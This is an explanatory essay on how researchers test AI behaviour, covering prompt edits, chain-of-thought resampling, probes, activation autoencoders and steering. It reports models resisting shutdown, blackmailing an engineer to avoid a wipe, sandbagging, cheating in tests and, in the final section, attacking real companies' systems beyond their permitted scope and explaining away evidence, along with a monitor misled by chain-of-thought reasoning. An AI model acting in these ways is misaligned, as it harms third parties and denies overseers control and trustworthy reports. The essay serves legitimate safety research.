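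Google DeepMind's other versions narrow this down somewhat. The team added the threat of a wipe to bring out any drive to survive, but they added it to a prompt that had already brought resistance to zero, so the test could detect only a drive strong enough to override the clearest instruction. Adding the threat to the second version would have been a more sensitive test, because compliance there was 84% and could have moved either way. The version with the shutdown after the maths is more informative, since it removes the conflict without clarifying the instructions. Gemini never resisted in that version, though a model with a strong drive to stay on would still have had reason to.

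The two teams disagree less than it may seem. Palisade's researchers replied that they had never attributed the resistance to a drive to survive, and that they too thought the models resisted largely to finish the task. Google DeepMind accepts that its results don't rule out a mild preference for survival, and argues only that this test is too sensitive to wording to measure one.

Researchers still disagree about how worrying the behaviour is. Google DeepMind mainly sees a risk of accidents, in which unclear instructions lead to unintended harm. Others answer that safety researchers have long worried about AI systems resisting shutdown because almost any task is easier to finish while the system is running. On that view, it is hardly reassuring that the model was trying to finish its task, and a sentence that stops the behaviour in one test may not stop it in the next. Both sides expect the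 edit to work, so its success can't settle the disagreement. A better test would give the model many different tasks, with a general instruction to respect its users' wishes and no mention of shutdown.

### Testing a stated reason

Whenever Gemini failed to comply in the second version, it wrote in its chain of thought that it needed to complete its task or at least save its progress. But a model can write a reason that doesn't influence what it does. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested stated reasons by editing the chain of thought itself.

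Macar and colleagues used a scenario designed by researchers at Anthropic. The model plays an email assistant at a company that plans to wipe it at five o'clock. The emails reveal that Kyle, the only person who can stop the wipe, is having an affair, and the model sometimes threatens to expose him. For each of four models, they collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail. At every sentence, they discarded the rest of the chain and had the model write 100 continuations. Another model then sorted the outcomes into six kinds, from accepting the wipe to explicit blackmail.

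To measure how much a sentence matters, they compared the outcomes when the sentence stays with the outcomes when the model writes something different in its place:

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A | Sᵢ) ]

Here Sᵢ is the original sentence, Tᵢ is the new one, and ≉ means that the two differ in meaning, as judged by a program that scores their similarity. A and A′ are the outcomes with the original and the new sentence. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

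D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σₐ p(a) ln( p(a) / q(a) )

It is zero if the sentence makes no difference to the outcomes, and it grows as they move apart.

By this measure, all kinds of sentence seemed about equally important. But after a sentence is removed, the model often writes the same idea again a little later, which hides the effect of removing it. Macar and colleagues therefore also measured resilience, the number of times they had to remove an idea before it stopped reappearing. They resampled from the sentence onwards and looked for the closest match in the new text. If the match was close enough, they added one to the count and resampled from the matching sentence. They stopped when no close match appeared.

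They then calculated a second kind of importance, using only continuations in which the idea never came back:

importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for all j ≥ i) ‖ p(A | Sᵢ) ]

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models and usually disappeared after one to four rounds. Their importance++ was about 0.001 to 0.003. If a model blackmails Kyle in 70% of continuations and takes one other action in the rest, a divergence that small corresponds to a change of two to four percentage points. A hundred continuations of one sentence aren't enough to distinguish such a change from chance, so the finding depends on averages over many sentences. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect.

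The result for plans is partly built into the measure, because a continuation that never returns to the idea of threatening Kyle is unlikely to end with a threat to him. Selecting continuations by what they leave out can also select runs that were already likely to end differently. Neither problem easily explains why leaving out statements about survival had so little effect, and inserting them made almost no difference either.

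So writing that they wanted to survive probably did not cause the models to blackmail Kyle. A tendency towards self-preservation may still have affected the outcome without appearing in those sentences, since the emails about the wipe stayed in the context throughout. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and don't treat it as definitive.

### Sentences the model might have written

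Researchers often test a chain of thought by inserting a sentence and watching what the model does next. Macar and colleagues compared this with letting the model supply the sentence. They inserted doubts, ethical concerns, pauses or alternatives into the blackmail reasoning and into similar reasoning about whistleblowing. Some insertions were written by hand, by different models, or by the same model at a different point. Researchers call these "off-policy" because the model would probably not have written them there. For "on-policy" insertions, they had the model write many possible next sentences and picked those with the intended meaning.

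Off-policy insertions, which were handwritten, changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing only slightly and inconsistently. On-policy insertions, which the model generated itself, had larger, more consistent effects, and some kinds of sentence eliminated the behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, the model continued as if nothing had been inserted after 24.5% of the handwritten sentences and 11.4% of its own. In one case, Macar and colleagues inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this" just after a model noted that the wipe required Kyle's passcode, and the model went on discussing Kyle's keycard. In another, they inserted "However, that's speculative" as the model considered whether Kyle's lover might have the passcode, and the model turned to writing to the board.

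The on-policy sentences' advantage can't come from who wrote them, because the probability of each continuation depends only on the text. The handwritten sentences must be worded differently, and most likely they fit the surrounding text badly. For example, "I'm not sure about this" doesn't make clear what "this" is, so it can easily have little effect on the continuation. For a similar reason, a recorded vervet call makes a better playback than a person's imitation of one. But the on-policy sentences may also have expressed stronger or more specific doubts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fit.

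In mathematics, by contrast, the model ignored only 9.2% of handwritten insertions but 32.3% of its own, perhaps because a correction to a sum makes sense wherever it appears. A researcher therefore can't assume that either kind of edit will have a stronger effect. The choice also depends on what she wants to know. A developer who plans to interrupt a model's reasoning with a standard warning should test that warning, however odd it looks there, but to learn how a doubt would have affected the original run, the researcher needs one the model could plausibly have written.

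### Reasoning moved to another prompt

Researchers can also replace the prompt and keep the reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They ran each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without, then chose 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of runs that gave the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each, they found a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

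They then pasted these chains into a prompt that had no hint. They started with the first sentence and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on. The more of the chain the model received, the more often it gave the hinted answer. The rate usually climbed gradually, with no single sentence accounting for the increase. This suggests that the hint had affected the written reasoning as well as the final choice, since neutral reasoning should have made little difference when pasted in.

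Part of that climb is expected, since any chain of thought that ends at B will favour B more strongly as it nears the end. A useful comparison would be chains that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. But the experiment shows that the text carried some of the bias after the hint was removed. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". They also found that the word "Wait", which often comes before a model reconsiders, appeared 30% less often when there was a hint. A reader checking such a chain for a false statement may not find one.

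They also had a small model decide whether to interview job applicants, changing only the name on each CV. The model wrote different kinds of sentence about candidates with different names, and the differences tended to match the bias in its decisions. To estimate the effect of each kind of sentence, they resampled once from every sentence in hundreds of chains and averaged over similar sentences. This takes much less computing than generating 100 continuations for each sentence, which would mean 8,000 runs for an 80-sentence chain. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the model had in practice already decided. The reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the chance of a yes by up to 7.5 percentage points.

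### When an edit misses its target

An edit may fail to change what the researcher meant to change. In a test that Aditya and Gerson adapted from earlier work, a model learns that if it scores above 50% in arithmetic, its developers will not release it and will train it to forget the subject. DeepSeek's R1 deliberately scored 50% or less about 60% of the time. Its chain of thought suggested it believed the user wanted a low score, so Aditya and Gerson added a sentence explaining that they wanted to measure its maximum ability. R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs. It often acknowledged the new sentence, then argued that it had to do badly to be released.

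Two more elaborate edits brought the rate down to between 4% and 7%. Gerson and Aditya, in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, describe one that removed a confusing phrase, lengthened the document and marked the section on consequences as meant for developers only. They think R1 had misunderstood the user, and the results are consistent with that. But the edit made three changes at once, so nobody can tell from the final rate which of them mattered. The same edits stopped o3 from underperforming, but wider tests make confusion a less convincing explanation of o3's behavior. It sometimes underperformed even without the confusing phrase, and it did not underperform when the threatened consequences were unrelated to its release or its abilities.

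An edit may also change behaviour simply by making the situation look more artificial. Another model, Kimi K2 Thinking, often cheated in a number-guessing test by reading the file that contained the answer. When Aditya and Gerson presented the test as a casual game, cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5%. But the model's reasoning also more often included speculation that the game was a puzzle with a hidden trick, which gave it another reason to look for the file. The true effect of lowering the stakes may therefore have been larger than the measured one. In the shutdown test, 89% of Gemini's failures after an advance instruction included similar speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

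An edit that has no effect also doesn't prove that a factor is irrelevant. In the investor email test, moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the disclosure rate only from 65% to 59%, which could be chance. After Aditya and Gerson had removed most of the other reasons for concern, the same move lowered it from 19% to 3%. The original test contained so many reasons to disclose that removing one made little difference. Testing each factor separately would have missed the effect of the company's location.

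They advise reading the chain of thought after every edit to check how the model understood it, and testing each factor with several different edits. If all the edits change the rate in the same direction, their separate side effects are less likely to be the cause. Comparing models also helps. When a note about tampering with a test came from a whistleblowing employee instead of an earlier copy of the model, R1's rate of hiding the tampering fell from 46.9% to 7.4%. Other models' rates at most halved, so a general oddity in the new note probably can't explain R1's drop.

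A researcher also chooses her edits with some explanation in mind, and with enough attempts she can probably find a wording that removes almost any behaviour. Finding an alarming behaviour may also take a long search, and UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* acknowledges the criticism that such searches leave it unclear how common the behaviour is in ordinary use. So she should report every wording she tried, as she would with sample replies. She can also test only the explanations she has thought of. If the model deletes the test because of a misleading file name, she won't discover this by rewriting the deadline sentence, unless something in the transcripts makes her notice the file.

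## Is reading a model's activations observation or intervention?

So far the researcher has changed what the model read and counted what it did. She can also record its activations, the numbers it computed between reading the deadline sentence and deleting the test. Studying them may lead her to explanations she hasn't thought of.

To record from neurons inside an animal's brain, biologists have to pass an electrode through the skull, which damages some tissue. A good array picks up a few hundred of the roughly 70 million neurons in a mouse brain, and if it shifts overnight, it may pick up different ones the next day. A tracking collar is less invasive, but it mostly records where the animal goes, and a heavy one can slow the animal down. Biologists must fit either instrument before the events they want to record.

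Copying a model's activations doesn't change the run, because the program computes the same numbers whether or not anyone saves them. The researcher can copy all of them, or recompute them almost exactly from the transcript months later. A Qwen model with seven billion weights passes 3,584 numbers per token from each layer to the next. Over 28 layers and a thousand-token transcript, that comes to about 100 million numbers.

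Copying the activations is therefore observation. If she records them with and without the deadline sentence and compares the two sets, she is running an experiment on how the sentence changes the activations. She still doesn't know whether that change led to the deletion. To find out, she has to alter the activations themselves.

### Probes

Nobody can read 3,584 numbers directly, so researchers train a much smaller program to find patterns in them. A probe is a classifier that predicts some property of the text from the activations alone. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, use truth as an example. Researchers collect sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary", and label each one true or false. They run the model on the sentences and save the activations from one layer. The simplest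 kind of probe then computes

P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the results match the labels as closely as possible. The researchers then try the probe on new sentences.

A high score shows that something in the activations correlates with the labels, but that something may not be truth. Most true sentences are also widely believed, so the probe may have learned to detect popular opinion. Friedman and Duede describe an early truth probe, trained on affirmative sentences, that failed on negated ones. Later probes did better on negated sentences. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, describes probes that separated a Llama model's honest replies from its deceptive ones almost perfectly but also reacted to some texts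 that were merely about deception.

A powerful probe may also score well for reasons that have little to do with the model. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained probes to recover an object's colour from the activations of six models. The right colour was among a probe's ten best guesses 82% to 88% of the time. The figure was 88% to 99% in a control test, so the first result was not evidence that the models had encoded the colour.

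Even when the information is there, the model may not be using it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of information left over from earlier processing. A model might register that a user writes in British English and still carry that information when it deletes the test. One check is to remove what the probe found and see whether the model does worse. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), researchers who tried this in 2021 found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model depended on the information.

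### Descriptions in English

A probe can detect only the property that its labels describe. If a misleading file name caused the deletion, the researcher would have to suspect the file name before she could train a probe for it. A natural language autoencoder is meant to avoid this problem by describing an activation in words, so that she doesn't have to choose a property in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built these autoencoders for three of Anthropic's Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

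Each autoencoder consists of two altered copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in the place where a word would normally go and writes four or five short snippets about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only those snippets and computes an estimate of the original activation. Training rewards the verbaliser when the estimate is close. The usual score is

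fraction of variance explained = 1 − (mean of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (mean of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h is the activation, ĥ is the estimate and h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The Claude autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Descriptions can do well on this score without being true, or even in English. In some early attempts the text turned to gibberish while the score went up. The team therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to work out what a model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, and first trained both copies on its summaries. The main training then used activations from ordinary text, with no summaries. So the verbaliser learned its way of describing activations from another model's guesses, which were based on the text alone.

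The descriptions contain many made-up claims. One description for a passage on Korean royal history named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, another model checked the claims that the Opus 4.6 autoencoder made about its input. It confirmed 64% of the claims about general themes, but only 24% of those about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), which used other models, unsupported details increased even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour.

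*How robust are natural language autoencoders* also directly tests whether a good score depends on true descriptions. The researchers trained two autoencoders on a small Qwen model, one starting from Claude's ordinary guesses and the other from guesses they had told Claude to make false. The final scores were 0.70 and 0.68, but a Claude model judged 7.6% of the first autoencoder's claims plausible and only 0.7% of the second's. Both usually got the last word of the passage right, which may be most of what the reconstructor needs. A high score evidently doesn't guarantee true descriptions, though the test used one small model and the Claude autoencoders are clearly more accurate.

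Denamganaï found the same weakness by checking which of two descriptions led the reconstructor closer to the real activation. The original description did better than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It did better than versions with one altered claim, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", only 60.2% of the time, which could be chance with 35 conversations. The test assumed the original descriptions were true. Since many such claims are false, some comparisons may have compared two false claims, which would pull the result towards 50%.

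Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, explain why this happens. Suppose a description links an activation to apologetic vocabulary and adds that the model is choosing a gentler way to deliver bad news. The link to apologetic vocabulary may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. The claim about the model's choice, which is the part a safety researcher cares about, could be wrong without lowering the score.

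A true description may also tell the researcher nothing new. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that, on some tasks, a model could do as well from the input text as from the activations. If a description mentions a deadline, it may only be summarising the researcher's prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for themes that recur over several tokens, then testing them with another method.

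### Steering and patching

Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v is the direction, and α sets how far to move the activations along it. A common way to get v is to average the activations for two sets of texts, such as urgent and unhurried requests, and subtract one average from the other. If the model deletes more tests as α rises, and random vectors of the same size have no such effect, then moving the activations along v causes deletions.

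The model may not use this direction when nobody is steering it. Strong steering can produce activations that no text would produce, and Ravfogel and colleagues found that steering can have side effects on unrelated text. A demanding test compares steering with the real change it is supposed to imitate. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, defines success this way. If researchers raise the recorded height of a mug in the activations, the model should move the robot's arm as it would if the mug were actually higher.

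Activation patching copies internal state from one run of a model into another. The researcher replaces the deadline sentence with a harmless one of the same number of tokens, so that positions in the two texts line up. She runs the harmless version and saves its activations at one point, for example the last token of that sentence in layer 15. Then she runs the deadline version, overwrites its activations at the same point with the saved ones, and lets the model continue. She repeats this patched run many times.

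If deletions fall from 11% to 4%, the activations she replaced carried information about the deadline that contributed to the deletions. She can also patch activations from the deadline version into the harmless one to test whether they are enough to bring the deletions back. If a patch changes nothing, the deadline may still matter, because its influence can reach the output through other tokens or layers. The patched values at least come from the model's own processing of a real text, although the mixture of two runs may never arise without patching.

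Removing information is harder than it sounds. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), researchers took the direction that a probe had learned and subtracted it from the activations:

h′ = h − (h · w)w

where w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. This hurt the models' accuracy more than removing any of 200 comparable random directions did, so the direction mattered. But the information was still present in what remained. A model that carries on normally after such a removal may therefore have used the remaining information, and its success doesn't show that it never needed the information at all.

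### Switching neurons on with light

Neuroscientists gained similar control in the mid-2000s with optogenetics. They give chosen neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein, usually with a virus, and switch those neurons on or off within milliseconds by shining light through an optical fibre in the brain. Before optogenetics, they could stimulate a region with an electrode, but the current also affected other cells nearby.

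One well-known experiment came close to patching. In 2012 Susumu Tonegawa's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported tagging neurons that were active while mice learned to fear one chamber. The neurons were in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. The researchers then put the mice in a different chamber, where they had never had a shock, and the mice froze when the researchers switched on the tagged neurons with light.

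This shows that activating those neurons can be enough to cause the fear, but not that a mouse needs them to remember the first chamber. Patching results have the same limit. But patching restores the exact values at any layer and token the researcher chooses, whereas the light made the tagged cells fire without reproducing their original firing pattern, and it reached only a small part of the brain. The researcher can also return to the same point and run the model unpatched, while the mouse still has the fibre in its head and remembers the first trial.

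### Putting readings to the test

The experiment that Šekrst and Geld use as their standard combines a reading with an intervention. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Using a more readable stand-in for the model, they found a pattern associated with Texas that became active before the model answered "Austin". This suggested that the model worked out the state first and then its capital. When they replaced the Texas pattern with one for California, the original model answered "Sacramento". If the model had not been using the pattern, its answer should have stayed the same.

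Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got a less clear result with poetry. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the autoencoder's description at the line break suggested that the model already planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the second line usually ended in "mouse" or "house", but the steering worked only about half the time and some of the endings were garbled. Replacing the activation outright had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it worked consistently on Haiku 3.5.

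The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the steering may have made that word more likely, with no plan involved. A second experiment avoided this problem. The team asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt included a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model always gave an odd number without that line, but with it nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The descriptions did mention the reward for even numbers.

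The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in these descriptions and steered with the difference at a single token of the prompt. They averaged over five descriptions each time and repeated the procedure ten times. This made odd answers much more common than steering with a random direction did, and every answer was still a number. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the team had trouble reproducing it through Anthropic's public service.

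Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this as evidence that the description had captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influenced the choice, but point out that a representation of the instructions, or a leaning towards certain outputs, would respond to the steering in the same way. The experiment supports the causal claim well, but it can't justify describing what the activation represents as a belief.

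Interventions can also contradict what a reading suggests. *Steerable but Not Decodable* tested 72 combinations of model and task with three decoding methods of increasing power. In five combinations, none of the methods could find the right answer in the activations, which suggested that the model didn't have it. Yet steering the model with a direction taken from worked examples of the task made it give the right answer between 46% and 90% of the time. A failed reading is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information it needs.

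### Does interpretability need behaviour?

Friedman and Duede argue that much work on models' internals starts at the wrong level. Researchers who want to know whether a model has beliefs often list the features of beliefs: they are mostly true, fit together, apply across subjects and guide action. The researchers then look for an internal state with these features and call it a belief.

But states other than belief can meet the same conditions. A defence lawyer may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent, and reason and act accordingly, without believing it. To tell acceptance from belief, an observer has to see the person in other settings, because beliefs respond to evidence and stay fairly stable across settings, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake. A probe trained on true and false sentences can't separate the two, however accurate it is. Friedman and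 Duede conclude that researchers should study behaviour first, while varying the model's instructions, prompts, tools and earlier conversation.

They draw on a 2017 paper by the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues, who made a similar complaint about brain research just as new tools were making neurons easier to record and control. Krakauer's group argued that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather on its own. They also described research on weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings through an electric field. Researchers had mapped how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. They did not realise until they watched the fish hunt that such signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce narrow, local ones. When the researchers tried narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

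Friedman and Duede quote an opposing view from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, who say that behavioural evidence about language models is limited but "we have perfect internal access". That view relies too much on access, given how often probes and descriptions mislead. A better reply is that behavioural evidence can mislead too. Two models can behave alike in every setting tried so far, but for different reasons. For example, a model that recognises tests may behave well in all of them.

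Activation readings can pick up signs that a model recognises a test even when it writes nothing about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6 and sampled descriptions of the model's activations at 50 tokens in each transcript. In 10 of the evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts had at least one description suggesting that the model thought it was being tested, and in seven of those 10 the model never wrote anything to suggest this. The measure generally fell when the team made the prompts more realistic. It also rose when they steered the model towards recognising a test and fell when they steered it away. Šekrst and Geld object that a state that merely tracked how artificial a prompt looks would behave in the same way. They are right that the results are ambiguous, but in those seven evaluations only the readings revealed the signal.

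Reading a model's activations can also help identify a cause that is hard to find from behaviour alone. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of the model's activations referred to Russian long before it wrote any, as though it had taken the user for a Russian speaker. This led the team to suspect that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language, and they found such examples.

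Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods are worth pursuing, and a researcher can vary the setting as they want and record activations each time. If she suspects that a direction stands for a belief, she can raise the stakes of a mistake, or give the model new evidence, and see whether the direction and the behaviour change together. Their argument does show that she can't skip this step, because the same activations would fit a belief, an acceptance or a summary of the prompt.

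The cognitive scientist Sean Trott noted in 2023 that researchers know every weight in an open model, unlike the connections in a brain, but "a matrix of numbers doesn't tell us much on its own" (*In cautious defense of LLM-ology*). The researcher can save all 100 million activations from Tuesday's run without changing any of them. But to learn which ones have to do with the deadline, she has to change the text, change the activations and watch what the model does.

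## What changed when real incidents were rerun?

The model that deletes a failing test is an invented example. In the summer of 2026, researchers used the same methods on runs in which Claude models had broken into real companies' computer systems.

On 30 July Anthropic, which makes Claude, disclosed three such incidents. In each, a model was taking a security test that required it to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models often described what they found online as a simulation. Anthropic accepted these descriptions and explained that the models had apparently attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise.

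It withdrew this explanation on 9 September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). By then its researchers had read the chains of thought more thoroughly, questioned copies of the models, resampled from edited transcripts and read activations. They now thought the models had tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue the task. They also regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

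### The same evidence without the history

The most serious incident involved Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Over the course of 1,881 actions, it published harmful software in a public code library. Fifteen outside systems installed the software, and the model used login details that one of them had leaked to enter a security company's database. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that install new software to inspect it.

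Mythos 5 was right that its original target was simulated, but it kept describing its environment as a simulation after it had reached the real internet. To test whether it could have recognized the difference, the researchers showed its tool results one at a time to fresh copies of the model, without the earlier context. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly identified the results as real for about 1% of its actions, treated them as simulated for 72%, and not addressed the question for the other 27%.

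The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the copies had to answer a direct question and the original model could stay silent. Silence explains little of the gap, though, because the original model recognised a real system less than 2% of the time even when it took a position. A bigger problem is that the original model had information the copies lacked. Its instructions described a fictional company and ruled out internet access, which gave it a fair reason to doubt that anything it reached was real. The comparison can't separate the effect of these instructions from a bias towards finishing the task.

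Another incident gives a closer comparison because the model, an unreleased research model, had itself spent a long stretch of its run testing whether the internet it could reach was genuine. It interpreted 31% of the evidence from that stretch as signs of a real system, while a fresh copy interpreted 66% of it that way. The gap is smaller than for Mythos 5 but in the same direction. The research model concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet, and when the researchers reran the stretch, it reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

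### Questions put to a copy

Researchers can also interrupt a recorded run to ask the model what it is doing. They cut the transcript at some point, add a message from a human and sample the model's reply. They can ask the same question at hundreds of points, or several questions at the same point.

Anthropic asked copies of Mythos 5, at points throughout the transcript, whether their actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the software, about 88% of the answers were yes. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and later almost to zero, even though the model had seen more and more evidence that the internet was real. It jumped back to about 40% just after a compaction, in which a summary replaces the earlier text of a long run to save space. The answers therefore probably depended more on how earlier events were written up than on any settled view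 of the situation.

Copies also acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers described the reply as a private note that operators wouldn't read (27% of answers, compared with 13% otherwise). They acknowledged it slightly less often just after a dangerous action than just after a harmless one (13% compared with 17%). Anthropic calls both effects modest. It adds that collecting more answers at the same actions would hardly make the second estimate more precise, because those answers are highly correlated.

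When a copy admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was going ahead. In 56% of these cases, it took back the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. One copy first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1% or 2%. Anthropic argues that at least one of two contradictory answers can't be an honest report of what the model believes. That may not follow, since the second question could have changed the model's estimate, but it is suspicious that the changes favored going ahead.

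Asking the model a question also edits the transcript. The question brings up harm, which the model may not have considered in the original run, so the answer shows only what the model writes when asked. Leading questions make this worse. After a message pointed out that the research model had explained away the evidence against its theory, the model conceded at least some bias in every reply. A model that tends to agree with its users might have done the same whether or not it had been biased.

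### Signs of reality and a plain statement

The researchers could test the July explanation. If Mythos 5 attacked real systems because it thought they were simulated, it should attack less when there is stronger evidence that they are real. The researchers returned to two points early in the run, one before any harmful action and the other just before the model settled on its plan. At each point, they added details to the tool results that made the internet look more real or more fake, then let the model continue for five turns.

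At the second point, signs that the target was real made the model more likely to write that it might be, raising the share of runs in which it did so from about 11% to 88%. But the model still went beyond its permitted environment in about 45% of runs, whichever details it had seen. In one run, it wrote that it was looking at either the real thing or a very complete simulation, and that it would proceed regardless.

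When the researchers added a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the software by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to put it. So the model behaved as if any remaining doubt were enough to go ahead. This undermines the July account, which attributed the attacks to a sincere mistake, but it doesn't support the opposite account, that the model knew the truth and attacked anyway.

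The researchers suspected that the model kept going partly because it had already started. They inserted a message from the user saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without this reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped at once in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing in the context, in 55% when one of the model's own turns followed it, and in 40% when three did.

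Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. The edit may exaggerate the effect. The turns after the inserted reminder presumably come from a run that never contained one, so the edited transcript appears to show the model ignoring an instruction three times. The model might then ignore it a fourth time because that is a plausible continuation of the transcript. Letting the model write those turns after the reminder would avoid this problem, but some runs would then stop before the third turn.

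### A decision that seldom happened again

Near the end of its run, the research model recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped attacking it. A reader of the transcript could reasonably take this as a sign of good character, because the model did the right thing once it noticed its mistake.

The researchers resampled from that moment, letting the model take up to ten more actions, and it backed off in only 5.5% of reruns. They had picked that moment because something unusual and welcome had happened there, so a lower rate in the reruns was to be expected, but hardly one this low.

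Even so, the model's decision depended on the evidence. When the researchers replaced the real company's name with a fictitious one, the model never backed off. They also wrote the first words of its reasoning. It backed off 0% of the time when that opening called the internet simulated, and 100% of the time when it called the situation real. A neutral opening gave 14%, which is a fairer baseline for these two results than 5.5% because it includes any effect of inserting a sentence at all.

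We can't tell from a 5.5% stopping rate over ten actions how long the attack would have lasted. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every stretch of ten actions, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100. But if a run that continues once is likely to keep continuing for the same reasons, the model might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. Longer reruns could settle it, but they would rely on simulated surroundings for longer.

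Another edit makes the model look better. In the original run, the model's assigned target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model, which had no permitted way to quit, went looking for other targets. The researchers added an instruction that it could end the task without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. In every rerun with this instruction, the model gave up within four turns of discovering the shutdown. The original transcript alone couldn't have shown how much the lack of a permitted way to quit mattered.

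### Real, or allowed?

The third incident shows why one explanation shouldn't be applied to all the models. Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company, but it failed to find what it was looking for and came across a real company with nearly the same name. It wrote openly that the website and its users were real. When the researchers questioned copies of the model, the copies answered that the company was real 89% of the time and that the model had permission to access its systems 75% of the time.

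The two answers suggest different edits. The researchers could make the company look more real, or they could make the lack of permission clearer.

| Added to the transcript | Runs with any action against the company | Runs with more than reading pages or data |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
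| A firmer prohibition in the user's message | 0% | 0% |

The business record made almost no difference, as one would expect if the model already accepted that the company was real. The notices about permission made a large difference, which is good evidence that Opus 4.7 acted on an assumption about what it was allowed to do. It raised the question of ownership or permission in only 1.5% of reruns, so it had hardly examined that assumption. When the researchers asked copies of the model who exactly had granted permission, every one conceded that nobody had.

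### What the activations added

Anthropic also looked for signs that Mythos 5 doubted its own statements. Anthropic first used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in English but often invent details. The model had explicitly called its surroundings simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the descriptions suggested that something was real, though the model's nearby text did not. A second tool measured how closely the activations resembled those that usually come before a particular word. Words of doubt such as "perhaps" were prominent slightly more often where the model described the environment as simulated (11.6% of positions) than in comparable text (8.2%).

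The researchers rightly call these results weak and inconclusive on their own. The 19% figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the same tool finds "real" things in a true simulation. In 4% of the model's answers to questions, they found descriptions of it building a justification for continuing, but they acknowledge that the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, so the tool may only have summarised the text.

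An unplanned comparison gave further evidence that relying on written reasoning is dangerous. Anthropic ran its automated monitor, another Claude model that reads transcripts for dangerous behaviour, over the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions. When the researchers removed the chain of thought, leaving only the messages, tool calls and results, it flagged about half. The monitor had been persuaded by the reasoning that no real harm was involved, much as the people who wrote the July account had been. But hiding the chain of thought from monitors wouldn't solve the problem, because the monitor caught the research model's incident only because that model eventually wrote about the harm it had done.

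### Starting again from the beginning

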